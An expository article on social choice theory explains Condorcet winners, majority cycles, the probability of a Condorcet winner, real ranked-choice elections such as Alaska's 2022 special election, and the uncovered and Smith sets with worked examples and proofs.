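# The Condorcet winner and the uncovered set: deciding who wins by majority comparison, and what "Gillies" and "upward" covering mean

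## From ballots to majority comparisons

In a ranked election, voters list the candidates in order of preference. One way to decide the election is to compare the candidates two at a time, counting how many voters prefer each one to the other. A candidate who beats every other candidate in these comparisons is the Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French philosopher who proposed the idea in 1785. Some elections have no such candidate, so voting theorists have defined wider sets of acceptable winners. One of these, the uncovered set, contains the candidates whom no rival "covers". Roughly, one candidate covers another by beating them and doing at least as well as they do against the rest of the field.

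Covering has several definitions, but "Gillies covering" and "upward covering" are two names for the same relation (Berghammer and Schnoor 2013, *Relation-algebraic and Tool-supported Control of Condorcet Voting*). The usual definitions can differ only when some pair of candidates is tied (Duggan 2011, *Uncovered Sets*).

### Counting the ballots pair by pair

A ranked ballot lists candidates from most to least preferred. The ballot abcd ranks a first, b second, c third and d last. This ranking is strict, meaning it has no ties. Many real ballots let voters rank only some of the candidates. Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, treats the candidates a voter leaves out as tied for last. Someone who marks only a in a three-candidate race is therefore counted as preferring a to both b and c, with no preference between b and c.

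For any two candidates x and y, let n(xy) be the number of voters who rank x above y, and n(yx) the number who rank y above x. The notation comes from Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*. Then:

- x beats y if n(xy) is greater than n(yx);
- x ties y if n(xy) equals n(yx).

The margin of x over y is n(xy) − n(yx). With m candidates there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs to count, so three candidates make three pairs and ten make 45. Voters still vote only once, because a complete ranking shows which candidate the voter prefers in every pair.

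Example A has four candidates and three voters, whose ballots are abcd, dabc and bcda. Each row of the table shows which of two candidates each voter prefers.

| Pair | Voter 1 (abcd) | Voter 2 (dabc) | Voter 3 (bcda) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a | a | b | a beats b, 2–1 |
| a and c | a | a | c | a beats c, 2–1 |
| a and d | a | d | d | d beats a, 2–1 |
| b and c | b | b | b | b beats c, 3–0 |
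| b and d | b | d | b | b beats d, 2–1 |
| c and d | c | d | c | c beats d, 2–1 |

First choices alone would leave this election tied, with one vote each for a, b and d. The pairwise count has a clear result in all six rows, but the results do not form a ranking, because a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a. Such a cycle is known as the Condorcet paradox. It occurs here even though each voter has a consistent order. Each voter disagrees with exactly one step of the cycle: voter 1 ranks a above d, voter 2 ranks d above c, and voter 3 ranks b above a. As Miller stresses, a cycle always involves several different majorities, so no single group of voters wants all of the results.

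Example B has three candidates and four voters, with ballots abc, abc, cab and bca.

| Pair | Voter 1 (abc) | Voter 2 (abc) | Voter 3 (cab) | Voter 4 (bca) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a | a | a | b | a beats b, 3–1 |
| b and c | b | b | c | b | b beats c, 3–1 |
| a and c | a | a | c | c | a ties c, 2–2 |

There is no cycle here, but the result still differs from an individual ranking. The four voters together prefer a to b and b to c but split evenly between a and c, whereas a single voter who ranks a above b and b above c must rank a above c.

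### Drawing the results as arrows

The majority relation is the list of who beats whom across all pairs of candidates. It is usually drawn with a point for each candidate and an arrow from x to y whenever x beats y, though in some papers the arrow goes from loser to winner. Example A has six arrows: a → b, a → c, b → c, b → d, c → d and d → a. Example B has two, a → b and b → c, with no arrow between a and c because they tie. No pair has arrows in both directions, because x and y cannot each have more supporters than the other. This property is called asymmetry.

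A majority relation with no gaps is called a tournament, after the round-robin event in which every contestant meets every other once and no match can end in a draw. When ties are allowed, it is called a weak tournament, a term that Duggan uses, as do Brandt and Fischer (2008) in *Computing the Minimal Covering Set*. Example A is a tournament, and Example B is a weak tournament.

The arrows don't show the size of each win. All three voters in Example A put b above c, and only two of them put a above b, yet the two arrows look the same. Some voting rules also use the margins. Holliday, for instance, proposes electing the candidate with the most pairwise wins and, if several tie, the one among them with the smallest loss. Finding a Condorcet winner or an uncovered set requires only the arrows and the gaps.

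### Where ties come from

The simplest source of ties is an even number of voters. Suppose that all n voters submit strict rankings. Each voter ranks either x above y or y above x, so n(xy) + n(yx) = n, and the margin of x over y is 2n(xy) − n. This is odd when n is odd and even when n is even, so the margins in such an election are either all odd or all even, as *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (Holliday, Norman and colleagues, 2022) observes. Since zero is even, an odd number of voters with strict rankings never produces a tie. In Example A, with three voters, the winning margins are 1 and 3. In Example B, with four, the margins are 2, 2 and 0.

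Much of the theory starts from the case where the majority relation is a tournament. Miller ensures this by assuming an odd number of voters who all have strict preferences and never abstain.

An odd number of voters doesn't rule out ties when some voters are indifferent, because the number who take a side on a particular pair can still be even. If one of three voters ranks x above y, another ranks y above x, and the third leaves both off the ballot, the pair ties 1–1. Incomplete ballots are normal in political elections, so ties can occur there even with an odd turnout, but a large electorate makes them rare. Holliday describes pairwise ties as possible but extremely unlikely in large political elections, and sets them aside.

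Ties are more likely in a small committee than in a large electorate. If six members each chose between x and y by tossing a coin, they would split evenly 20 times in 64, or about 31% of the time. For a million voters, the chance would be under one in a thousand. Real voters do not toss coins, and lopsided contests tie less often than this, but the difference explains why people designing rules for a board or a jury have more reason to care about ties than people designing a national election.

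Ties can also come from the counting rule. Both examples use relative majority rule, also known as simple majority rule, which compares x's supporters with y's supporters and ignores everyone else. Under absolute majority rule, x beats y only if more than half of all voters rank x above y, and the pair ties if neither candidate has that much support. *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation* (Miller 2006) gives a case with seven voters, of whom 3 prefer x, 2 prefer y and 2 are indifferent. x beats y by 3 to 2 under relative majority rule, but they tie under absolute majority rule because x would need four supporters to win. The two rules agree whenever nobody is indifferent, because having more supporters than the opponent then means having more than half of the voters.

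According to Miller, absolute majority rule appears mostly in game-theoretic work, where it is convenient to call a majority a "winning coalition", a group large enough to impose its choice. Relative majority rule is more common in practice and in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions.

There is also a principled argument for relative majority rule, which Kenneth May published in 1952. May proved that with two candidates it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

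- it treats all voters alike;
- it treats both candidates alike;
- it never counts a vote against the candidate whom the voter supports;
- it produces only ties that any one voter could break by changing sides, or by moving into or out of indifference.

Absolute majority rule fails on the last point. In the seven-voter case, if one of y's two supporters became indifferent, x would lead 3 to 1, but the result would still be a tie.

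### Every pattern of wins and ties is possible

McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that any pattern of wins and ties among a finite number of candidates, and so any drawing of arrows and gaps, can arise from some set of strict ballots. This is why voting theorists so often argue from a drawing without listing any votes. The theorem doesn't show how often a given pattern occurs, so a drawing alone is evidence that a rule can produce a bad result, but not that it often will.

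The proof constructs the ballots. For each arrow x → y in the pattern, we add two voters. One ranks x first, y second, and then the remaining candidates in some fixed order. The other ranks the remaining candidates first, in the reverse of that order, followed by x and then y. Both voters rank x above y, but they disagree about every other pair, so together they add 2 to the margin of x over y and leave every other margin unchanged. For a pair that should tie, we add no voters.

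Applied to the pattern a → b → c with a tie between a and c, the recipe gives:

- abc and cab, for the arrow from a to b;
- abc and bca, for the arrow from b to c.

These are the four ballots of Example B.

The recipe uses far more voters than necessary. It takes m(m − 1) voters for a tournament on m candidates, which is twelve for the pattern in Example A, where three are enough. Miller cites a 1959 improvement by Stearns that needs at most m + 2 voters. If the number of voters is fixed, however, some patterns cannot be produced once there are enough candidates. Three voters can produce every tournament on up to seven candidates, but not every tournament on eight. The exact limit for five voters is still unknown. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, showed that five voters can produce every tournament on up to twelve candidates, and found several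 on 22 candidates that five voters cannot produce. The tournaments they found that five voters cannot produce are unusually even. In one with 23 candidates, every candidate beats exactly eleven others.

### From arrows to winners

To pick winners from a majority relation, we need a winning condition, which is a test that a candidate must pass to count as a winner. Berghammer and Schnoor work with two: being a Condorcet winner and belonging to the uncovered set.

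At most one candidate can be a Condorcet winner, since two candidates cannot both beat each other. Other conditions may select several candidates, and this is sometimes unavoidable for a rule that ignores who cast which ballot and what the candidates are called. Holliday and colleagues give the example of three voters with ballots abc, bca and cab. Replacing a with b, b with c, and c with a on every ballot gives the same three ballots in a different order. If the rule elects a, it must also elect b, because b takes a's place after the replacement. The same reasoning applies to b and c, so the rule must elect all three.

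For this reason Holliday defines a voting method as a procedure that returns a non-empty set of candidates, ideally with only one member. When the set has more than one member and there is only one seat to fill, a tiebreaker is needed. Miller describes three for a two-way tie. Favouring the status quo treats the alternatives unequally, and giving the chair a casting vote treats the voters unequally. A coin toss treats both equally but leaves the decision to chance.

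## Testing for a Condorcet winner

A Condorcet winner must beat every rival, so even one tie rules a candidate out. An election has at most one Condorcet winner, since two candidates cannot each beat the other.

One way to find the Condorcet winner is to count every pair and look for a candidate with m − 1 wins. A quicker test needs at most 2m − 3 comparisons, which for ten candidates means 17 instead of 45:

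1. List the candidates in any order and take the first as the current winner.
2. Compare the current winner with the next candidate on the list and keep whoever wins. If the two tie, drop both, and let the next candidate on the list become the current winner.
3. At the end of the list, compare the survivor with every candidate they have not yet met. A survivor who beats them all is the Condorcet winner. If the survivor loses or ties, or if nobody survives, the election has no Condorcet winner.

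Each candidate who drops out has failed to beat another candidate, so only the survivor can be a Condorcet winner. The final check is needed because the survivor may not have been compared with the candidates who dropped out early.

In Example A (ballots abcd, dabc and bcda), a beats b and c but then loses to d. This leaves only d, which has not yet been compared with b, and b beats d. These four comparisons show that there is no Condorcet winner. In Example B (abc, abc, cab and bca), a beats b and then ties c. The tie eliminates both a and c, so no candidate is left and the test ends after two comparisons.

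### Three rules, three winners

Suppose that nine voters cast these ballots:

- 4 voters rank abc;
- 3 voters rank cba;
- 2 voters rank bca.

Plurality voting counts only first choices, so a wins with four votes to c's three and b's two. Instant-runoff voting, which US election offices usually call ranked-choice voting, repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers each of that candidate's ballots to the next remaining candidate on it. Here b is eliminated first, both of b's ballots go to c, and c beats a by 5 to 4.

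Although few voters put b first, b beats a by 5 to 4 and c by 6 to 3, so b is the Condorcet winner. No voter puts b last.

### Candidates whom nobody beats

A candidate is undominated if no other candidate beats it, though some may tie with it. The set of undominated candidates is called the core, a term that also applies when the choice is among a continuum of policies. In Example B, a beats b and ties c, so a is undominated but is not a Condorcet winner. Because a beats b and b beats c, the core contains only a.

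Several candidates can be undominated at once, but only if they all tie one another. If one voter ranks abc and another ranks cba, every pair ties 1–1 and all three candidates are in the core. When a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only candidate in the core, because every other candidate loses to it. When no pair ties, an undominated candidate has won every comparison and is therefore the Condorcet winner.

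Some authors call an undominated candidate a weak Condorcet winner (e.g. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025, *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*). The name can mislead because an election may have several weak Condorcet winners, and a rule would still have to choose between them.

### Condorcet's paradox

Example A has neither a Condorcet winner nor an undominated candidate. Whoever takes office, a majority would rather have someone else:

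- if a wins, voters 2 and 3 prefer d;
- if b wins, voters 1 and 2 prefer a;
- if c wins, all three voters prefer b;
- if d wins, voters 1 and 3 prefer b.

Because the majority results contain a cycle, a committee that skipped the final check and elected the survivor would let the order of the list decide the outcome. Taking the candidates in the order a, b, c, d elects d, while the order d, c, b, a elects a. The order b, a, d, c elects c, even though every voter prefers b to c. To elect a defensible candidate in such a case, the committee needs a wider winning condition, such as the Smith set or the uncovered set.

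### How often random ballots produce a Condorcet winner

Theorists often estimate how common the paradox is by drawing each voter's ranking independently, with every ranking equally likely. They call this model impartial culture. Three voters and three candidates have 6³ = 216 possible combinations of ballots. A cycle occurs only if the voters hold the rankings abc, bca and cab, or the reverse rankings acb, cba and bac. The voters can hold each set in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, and a Condorcet winner exists 94.4% of the time.

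With more voters, the chance for three candidates falls towards 91.2%. Embar and Zeilberger (2022) quote the exact limit for having no winner, which Guilbaud found in 1952. It is 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3), or about 8.77%. Larger fields make a Condorcet winner less likely:

| Candidates | Chance with 3 voters | Limit for a large electorate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| 4 | 88.9% | 82.5% |
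| 5 | 84.0% | 74.9% |
| 6 | 79.8% | 68.5% |
| 7 | 76.1% | 63.1% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 58.5% |

In 1974 Kelly conjectured that the chance of a Condorcet winner always falls as voters or candidates are added. Kim and Shin proved this for odd numbers of voters in *Kelly's Conjectures on Condorcet Winner Probabilities for Odd Electorates* (October 2026). They showed that adding two voters always lowers the chance when there are at least three candidates, and that adding one candidate always lowers it when there are at least three voters.

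Their proof starts from an exact formula. Imagine that each ballot gives every candidate a random score between 0 and 1, and fix candidate a's scores at u₁ to uₙ. On ballot i, a rival scores below a with probability uᵢ. Let W(u) be the chance that this happens on more than half of the ballots, so that a beats the rival. The rivals' scores are independent, so a beats all m − 1 of them with probability W(u)^(m−1). Averaging over a's possible scores, and adding up the equal chances of the m candidates, gives

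C(m, n) = m ∫ W(u)^(m−1) du,

where C(m, n) is the chance that m candidates and n voters produce a Condorcet winner. Kim and Shin compare odd electorates by adding a voter to an even electorate or removing one from it. The extra voter can create a majority only when the others split evenly. Their argument relies on that even split, and it doesn't cover electorates of even size.

When the number of voters, n, is even, a tie can prevent a candidate from being the Condorcet winner. Caizergues and colleagues worked out how fast the probability that a Condorcet winner exists approaches its limit as n grows. For odd n, the probability is close to the limit even in small electorates, but for even n it falls short by an amount proportional to 1/√n. With three candidates the shortfall is about 1.2/√n, so an electorate of 100 has a Condorcet winner about 80% of the time, compared with 91% for an electorate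 of 101.

As the number of candidates grows, the large-electorate limit of the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls to zero, as *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* confirms with a simple proof. Pittel (2025), in *On Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner*, extended this to elections in which voters and candidates increase together, as long as the number of voters grows much faster than the fourth power of the number of candidates. The probability also falls toward zero when there are few voters and many candidates. With three voters and m candidates, it is roughly 2.78/√m, which is under 3% for 10,000 candidates. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, found the corresponding rate for every fixed odd number of voters.

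A Condorcet winner is least likely when voters choose at random among only the "rotated" rankings, such as abc, bca and cab. Sauermann disproved the claim, sometimes made, that fully random rankings are the worst case. Three voters choosing among the rotated rankings have a Condorcet winner 7 times in 9, or 78%, compared with 94.4% under fully random rankings. As the number of voters grows, the chance under rotated rankings falls to zero, while the chance under fully random rankings stays above 91%. Tsetlin and colleagues had shown that fully random rankings maximise cycles among three candidates in large electorates, but only if the voters' underlying preferences have no built-in majority cycle.

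### How often real elections have one

Real voters do not rank candidates at random, and Condorcet winners are much more common than the model suggests. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked four collections of ranked ballots:

| Ballots | Contests | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US elections, 1998–2024 | 538 | 536 (99.6%) |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) |
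| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 328 (100%) |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) |

Only two of the 538 US elections, which averaged five candidates, lacked a Condorcet winner. If voters ranked candidates at random, about a quarter of large five-candidate elections would lack one. The online polls are much smaller. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots, so ties and narrow reversals are more likely than in a public election.

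Elections in which one candidate gets more than half of the first choices inflate the US figure somewhat, because that candidate is automatically the Condorcet winner. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, left these elections out and collected 182 that went to at least a second round. An earlier analysis of 147 of them had found one election without a Condorcet winner and one in which the Condorcet winner lost.

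Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022 is another case of a losing Condorcet winner. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, faced two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin, under instant-runoff voting. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, reconstructed the pairwise results:

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| Begich and Peltola | Begich beats Peltola, 87,859–79,451 |
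| Begich and Palin | Begich beats Palin, 101,217–63,618 |
| Peltola and Palin | Peltola beats Palin, 91,266–86,026 |

Begich was the Condorcet winner but had the fewest first choices, with 53,810 to Palin's 58,973 and Peltola's 75,799, so he was eliminated first. Peltola then defeated Palin in the final round. In the regular election that November, Peltola was both the Condorcet winner and the official winner, according to *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023).

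In the same month, a school board race in Oakland, California, had no Condorcet winner. McCune (2023), in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*, found that Manigo beat Hutchinson 11,370–11,322, Hutchinson beat Resnick 12,421–12,165, and Resnick beat Manigo 12,352–11,753. Todd and Volić report slightly different margins but the same cycle. Manigo beat Hutchinson by only 48 votes, so if 49 of the voters who ranked only Manigo had stayed at home, Hutchinson would have been the Condorcet winner.

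### Why elect the Condorcet winner?

The main argument for electing the Condorcet winner is that no majority agrees on another candidate it would rather have. If any other candidate is elected, a majority prefers the Condorcet winner. In the nine-voter election, electing a goes against the five voters who prefer b to a, and electing c goes against the six who prefer b to c.

A Condorcet winner also remains the Condorcet winner if any of the losers withdraw, because the remaining comparisons don't change. Under instant-runoff voting, a loser's withdrawal can change the winner. If Palin had not run in Alaska, the same ballots would have elected Begich instead of Peltola.

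Another argument for electing the Condorcet winner is that it gives no individual or group a reason to misreport their preferences, provided that every possible set of ballots has a Condorcet winner. Suppose that x is the Condorcet winner on sincere ballots, and that every voter in some group prefers y to x. These voters already rank y above x, so changing their ballots cannot improve y's result against x. Since x still beats y, y cannot become the Condorcet winner.

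A Condorcet winner always exists when the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the candidates can be arranged along a line, for instance from left to right, so that each voter likes the candidates on either side of their favourite less the further they are from it. The Condorcet winner is then the median voter's favourite, because against a rival on one side, that voter and everyone on the other side form a majority. With an even number of voters, at least one candidate is always undominated, as *Map of Elections* (2024) notes. The nine-voter election is single-peaked with the candidates in the order a, b, c, and its median voter ranks b first.

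The protection fails if voters can create a cycle. Suppose the three cba voters, who want c instead of b, vote cab. Now a beats b 7–2, b beats c 6–3 and c beats a 5–4. There is no Condorcet winner, so the result depends on the backup rule. If that is instant-runoff voting, c wins and the tactic succeeds. *Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2021) proposes a method of the same name that discards the narrowest win in each cycle and elects whoever is then unbeaten. Here it discards c's win over a and elects a, the last choice of the three voters, so the tactic backfires.

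### Objections and replies

#### Voters can do better by staying at home

Under some rules that always elect a Condorcet winner, voters can get a worse result by voting than by abstaining. Holliday and Pacuit retell an example by Hervé Moulin in which a first faces b, and the winner then faces c. Two voters rank abc, two rank bca and one ranks cab. a beats b 3–2, and c then beats a 3–2, so c is elected. If two more voters join with the ranking cba, b beats a 4–3 and then beats c 4–3, so b is elected instead of c, the new voters' favourite.

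This is a form of the no-show paradox. Moulin proved in 1988 that with at least four candidates and enough voters, the paradox can affect any rule that always names a single winner and elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

The paradox cannot arise, however, when there is a Condorcet winner both with and without the extra voters. Suppose that x is the Condorcet winner without them, and that they all prefer x to y. Their ballots widen x's lead over y, so y cannot be the Condorcet winner once they vote. This does not rule out the paradox in Moulin's example, where the first five ballots form a cycle. Holliday and Pacuit also show that Split Cycle avoids the version in the example, because adding voters who rank a winning candidate first never makes that candidate lose.

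Instant-runoff voting also has a no-show problem, meaning that voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by staying home. In Alaska, Begich would have won instead of Peltola if 6,000 voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had not voted.

#### Two districts can agree and still be overruled

If a candidate wins in each of two districts, we might expect the same candidate to win when the districts pool their ballots. Electing Condorcet winners can violate this. Consider two districts:

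- in the first, two voters rank acb, two rank cba and two rank bac;
- in the second, two voters rank abc and one ranks bac.

The first district is a perfectly balanced cycle, so a rule that treats voters and candidates alike must declare a three-way tie. In the second, a is the Condorcet winner, so a wins in both districts, though only jointly in the first. But in the combined election, b beats both a and c 5–4.

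Critics conclude that the balanced ballots of the first district should cancel out and leave a as the winner. A defender can answer that four of those six voters prefer b to a. The ballots balance only when all three candidates are considered together. The conflict also requires a district without a Condorcet winner. If the same candidate is the Condorcet winner in both districts, that candidate beats every rival in both, and so in the combined count.

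#### Strength of feeling doesn't count

Suppose three voters rank abc and two rank bca. Candidate a is the Condorcet winner, beating each rival 3–2, but two voters rank a last, while everyone ranks b first or second. The Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, elects b by 7 points to 6. Supporters of the Borda count can argue that b is the better compromise.

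One reply is that positions on a ballot are a poor measure of intensity. The two bca voters may dislike a intensely or only slightly, and their ballots look the same either way. The Borda result also depends on c, who has no chance of winning. If c withdraws, a defeats b by 3 points to 2. Voters can also gain by exaggerating. If the three abc voters move b to last place, b drops to 4 points and a wins with 6.

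These replies show the weakness of one alternative but don't answer the whole objection. A bare majority with a mild preference can still outvote a minority with a great deal at stake, and the Condorcet condition requires that result. Avoiding it would take ballots that record how strongly voters feel and some way to discourage them from exaggerating.

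## Finding the uncovered set when no pair is tied

If no pair is tied and there is no Condorcet winner, every candidate loses to someone. A loss to x is easier to defend if the candidate beats someone who beats x. The uncovered set leaves out any candidate who loses to some x and beats no one who beats x.

In a tournament, x covers y if x beats y and every candidate that y beats. The uncovered set consists of the candidates that no other candidate covers. Peter Fishburn (1977) and Nicholas Miller (1980) proposed it independently. In *Tournament Solutions*, Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein trace it to a concept that Donald Gillies used in game theory in 1959.

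A candidate can only cover someone whom they beat, so it is enough to check each arrow once. Example A (ballots abcd, dabc and bcda) has six arrows:

| Result | Whom the loser beats | Does the winner beat them all? |
|---|---|---|
| a beats b | c, d | No, d beats a |
| a beats c | d | No, d beats a |
| b beats c | d | Yes |
| b beats d | a | No, a beats b |
| c beats d | a | No, a beats c |
| d beats a | b, c | No, both beat d |

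Only b's win over c passes, so b covers c and the uncovered set is {a, b, d}.

Candidates c and d have one win each, but of the two only d is uncovered. Candidate d beats a, who beats both candidates that beat d, so neither of them covers d. Candidate c beats only d, and b beats both c and d, so b covers c.

### Comparing wins or comparing losses

We can also define covering by who beats the two candidates. On this definition, x covers y if x beats y and everyone who beats x also beats y. In Example A, only a beats b, and a also beats c, so b again covers c. When no pair is tied, the two definitions agree.

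Suppose first that x beats y and everyone y beats. Let z be any candidate who beats x. If y beat z, then x would beat z too, which is impossible because z beats x. So y does not beat z, and since no pair is tied, z beats y.

Now suppose that x beats y and that everyone who beats x also beats y. Let z be any candidate whom y beats. If z beat x, then z would beat y as well, which is impossible because y beats z. So z does not beat x, and since they cannot tie, x beats z.

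The last step in each half of the proof requires that no pair is tied. With ties, that step can fail and the definitions can give different results, which is why several versions of covering exist.

Miller lists eight ways to write the condition. They differ in whether we compare wins or losses, whether we count ties along with them, and whether x's record must be strictly better than y's or may be equal to it. In a tournament, all eight define the same relation, and the requirement that x beats y is redundant. If x beats everyone y beats, then y cannot beat x, because x would then have to beat itself. Since there are no ties, x must beat y.

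### Why the uncovered set is never empty

The core can be empty because majority wins can form a cycle. Covering cannot form one, for two reasons.

- Covering is asymmetric. If x covers y, then x beats y, so y does not beat x and cannot cover x.
- Covering is transitive, meaning that if x covers y and y covers z, then x covers z. Since y beats z and x beats everyone whom y beats, x beats z. Anyone whom z beats also loses to y, and therefore to x.

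We can find an uncovered candidate by starting with any candidate and, as long as the current one is covered, moving to a candidate who covers them. Covering is transitive, so each new candidate covers all the earlier ones. No candidate can appear twice, because they would then cover themselves. There are finitely many candidates, so the search ends, and it can end only at an uncovered one. Therefore, if a candidate is covered, some uncovered candidate covers them.

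The mathematical biologist H. G. Landau found a shortcut in 1953 while studying dominance in animal societies. A candidate with the most pairwise wins is always uncovered. If x covered y, then x would have all of y's wins plus the win over y, so y could not have the most. In Example A, a and b have the most wins, with two each, so both are uncovered. The shortcut doesn't determine whether c and d are.

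### The two-step rule

A candidate x is uncovered exactly when, for every other candidate y, x either beats y or beats someone who beats y. In the drawing of the majority relation, a path of one or two arrows leads from an uncovered candidate to each of the others.

This is true because y can fail to cover x in only two ways. Either y does not beat x, or x beats some candidate z whom y does not beat. Since there are no ties, x beats y in the first case. In the second, z beats y, unless z is y, and then x beats y directly. So y fails to cover x exactly when x reaches y in one or two steps, and x is uncovered when this holds for every other candidate y.

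In Example A, d reaches a directly, and reaches b and c through a. Candidate c reaches d directly and a through d, but needs three steps to reach b, so c fails the test.

For every rival, an uncovered candidate either beats that rival or beats someone else who does. An indirect win is weaker evidence against the rival being the better choice, since the rival may have won the direct comparison. It shows only that the rival's record is not better in every respect.

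Graph theorists call a candidate who passes the test a king, so their results about kings in tournaments are also results about uncovered candidates.

### Running the test with a matrix

For more than a few candidates, it is convenient to put the results in a table of zeros and ones. Let W be the matrix whose entry in row x and column y is 1 if x beats y and 0 otherwise. The corresponding entry of W², the product of W with itself, is

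(W²)ₓᵧ = Σ_k Wₓₖ Wₖᵧ.

Each term of the sum is 1 if x beats k and k beats y, and 0 otherwise, so the entry counts the two-step routes from x to y. Jeffrey Banks pointed out this use of the product in the 1980s, according to *Matrix-vector representation of various solution concepts* (2016).

The identity matrix I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so adding it to W + W² counts each candidate as reaching themselves. A candidate is uncovered exactly when their row in I + W + W² contains no zero. Brandt and colleagues attribute this form of the test to Olivier Hudry.

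We can find each row of W² by adding up the rows of W for the candidates whom x beats. In Example A, a beats b and c, so a's row in W² is the sum of b's row and c's row. With the columns in the order a, b, c, d, the full calculation is:

| Row | W | W² | I + W + W² |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 2 | 1 1 2 2 |
| b | 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 2 |
| c | 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 1 |
| d | 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 |

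A zero in row x, column y means that x cannot reach y in two steps, so y covers x and x is excluded from the uncovered set. The only zero here is in row c, column b, so b covers c.

The textbook way of multiplying two matrices takes about m³ steps for m candidates. Brandt and colleagues give a bound of about m^2.38 using faster methods, but either way, a computer takes negligible time for an election of normal size.

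### One uncovered candidate or at least three

If there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate is the only member of the uncovered set. The Condorcet winner beats every other candidate, and so covers them all and can't be covered by any of them. In Alaska's August 2022 election, for example, Begich covered both Peltola and Palin.

If there is no Condorcet winner, the uncovered set has at least three members. The proof uses a theorem by J. W. Moon, quoted in *Kings in Tournaments*, that any candidate who loses to someone loses to an uncovered candidate.

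To see why, suppose that x loses to at least one candidate. A smaller contest among only the candidates who beat x has an uncovered candidate, y, who reaches everyone else in that contest in at most two steps. Being in that contest, y also beats x. Because no pair is tied, x beats all the remaining candidates, so y reaches them through x. Therefore y is uncovered in the full election too.

Let u₁ be any uncovered candidate. Since u₁ is not a Condorcet winner, u₁ loses to someone, and by Moon's theorem loses to an uncovered candidate u₂. Likewise, u₂ loses to an uncovered candidate u₃. Candidate u₃ cannot be u₁, because u₁ lost to u₂, so there are at least three uncovered candidates. If we keep going, we must eventually return to a candidate we have already met, so the uncovered set contains a majority cycle.

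Without ties, the uncovered set cannot contain exactly two candidates, so anyone who finds two has miscalculated. This limits how useful the set is for filling a single seat, because it contains either the Condorcet winner alone or at least three candidates. In the Oakland school board race, all three candidates in the cycle were uncovered, so the condition excluded nobody.

### The Smith set keeps more candidates

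The Smith set, which some authors call the top cycle, also extends the idea of a Condorcet winner. It is the smallest non-empty set of candidates who each beat everyone outside the set.

There is always exactly one smallest set of this kind. The set of all candidates qualifies because nobody is outside it. If two qualifying sets each contained a candidate the other lacked, those two candidates would have to beat each other, which is impossible. So one of any two qualifying sets must contain the other, and the smallest lies inside all the rest.

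In Example A, the Smith set contains all four candidates. Nobody outside a qualifying set can beat anyone inside it, so a set that contains a must also contain d, who beats a. It must then contain c, who beats d, and b, who beats c. Starting from any other candidate leads around the same cycle.

The uncovered set always lies inside the Smith set. Let s be any member of the Smith set and x any candidate outside it. Then s beats x. Every member of the Smith set beats x, so x can beat only other outsiders, and s beats all of those too. Hence s covers x, so x is not in the uncovered set.

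An uncovered candidate reaches every rival in at most two steps, while a member of the Smith set reaches every rival by a chain of wins that can be any length. To prove the second statement, suppose some member x of the Smith set could not reach certain candidates. Neither x nor anyone x can reach would beat those candidates, so they would beat x and everyone x can reach. They would then form a qualifying set without x, which is impossible because every qualifying set contains the whole Smith set. In Example A, c is in the Smith set because c beats d, d beats a and a beats b, but c is covered because it needs all three steps to reach b.

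When no pair is tied, the Smith set and the uncovered set are always the same with three candidates. Both contain either the Condorcet winner alone or all three members of a cycle. They can differ with four or more candidates. In a larger field, finding the Smith set first and discarding everyone else can save work. This doesn't change the uncovered set, because anyone who beats a member of the Smith set is also a member, so the two-step routes between members never pass through an outsider.

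In Example A, all three voters prefer b to c, so c is Pareto-dominated, but it is still in the Smith set. A committee that picked a winner at random from the Smith set could elect c and leave every voter worse off than with b. The uncovered set excludes c because b covers it. The two voters who prefer c to d rank b above c, so they also prefer b to d, and b therefore beats both c and the only candidate c beats. Miller notes that, when no pair is tied, a candidate whom every voter prefers to another always covers that other candidate.

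The converse is false, since covering does not require unanimity. McGarvey's recipe produces twelve ballots that give the same six arrows as Example A, with every win by 7 to 5. Five of the twelve voters now prefer c to b, but b still covers c. The case for excluding c is that b beats c, and the only candidate who beats b also beats c. Anyone who thinks a two-vote margin is too small to exclude a candidate will need a condition that takes margins into account.

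### Justifying the result to winners and losers

A full table of pairwise results is hard to take in, and the reader would still have to apply the definition of covering. Two recent papers study how to find the smallest part of the table that proves the outcome for a particular candidate.

Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2025), in *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports*, studied proofs that a candidate is among the winners. A minimal support is a set of pairwise results that guarantees the candidate's place however the remaining comparisons turn out, and that loses this guarantee if any result is removed. For an uncovered candidate, every minimal support contains exactly m − 1 results, because the two-step rule requires the candidate to reach each of m − 1 rivals, and one arrow into each rival is enough.

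In Example A, three results prove that d is uncovered:

- d beats a;
- a beats b;
- a beats c.

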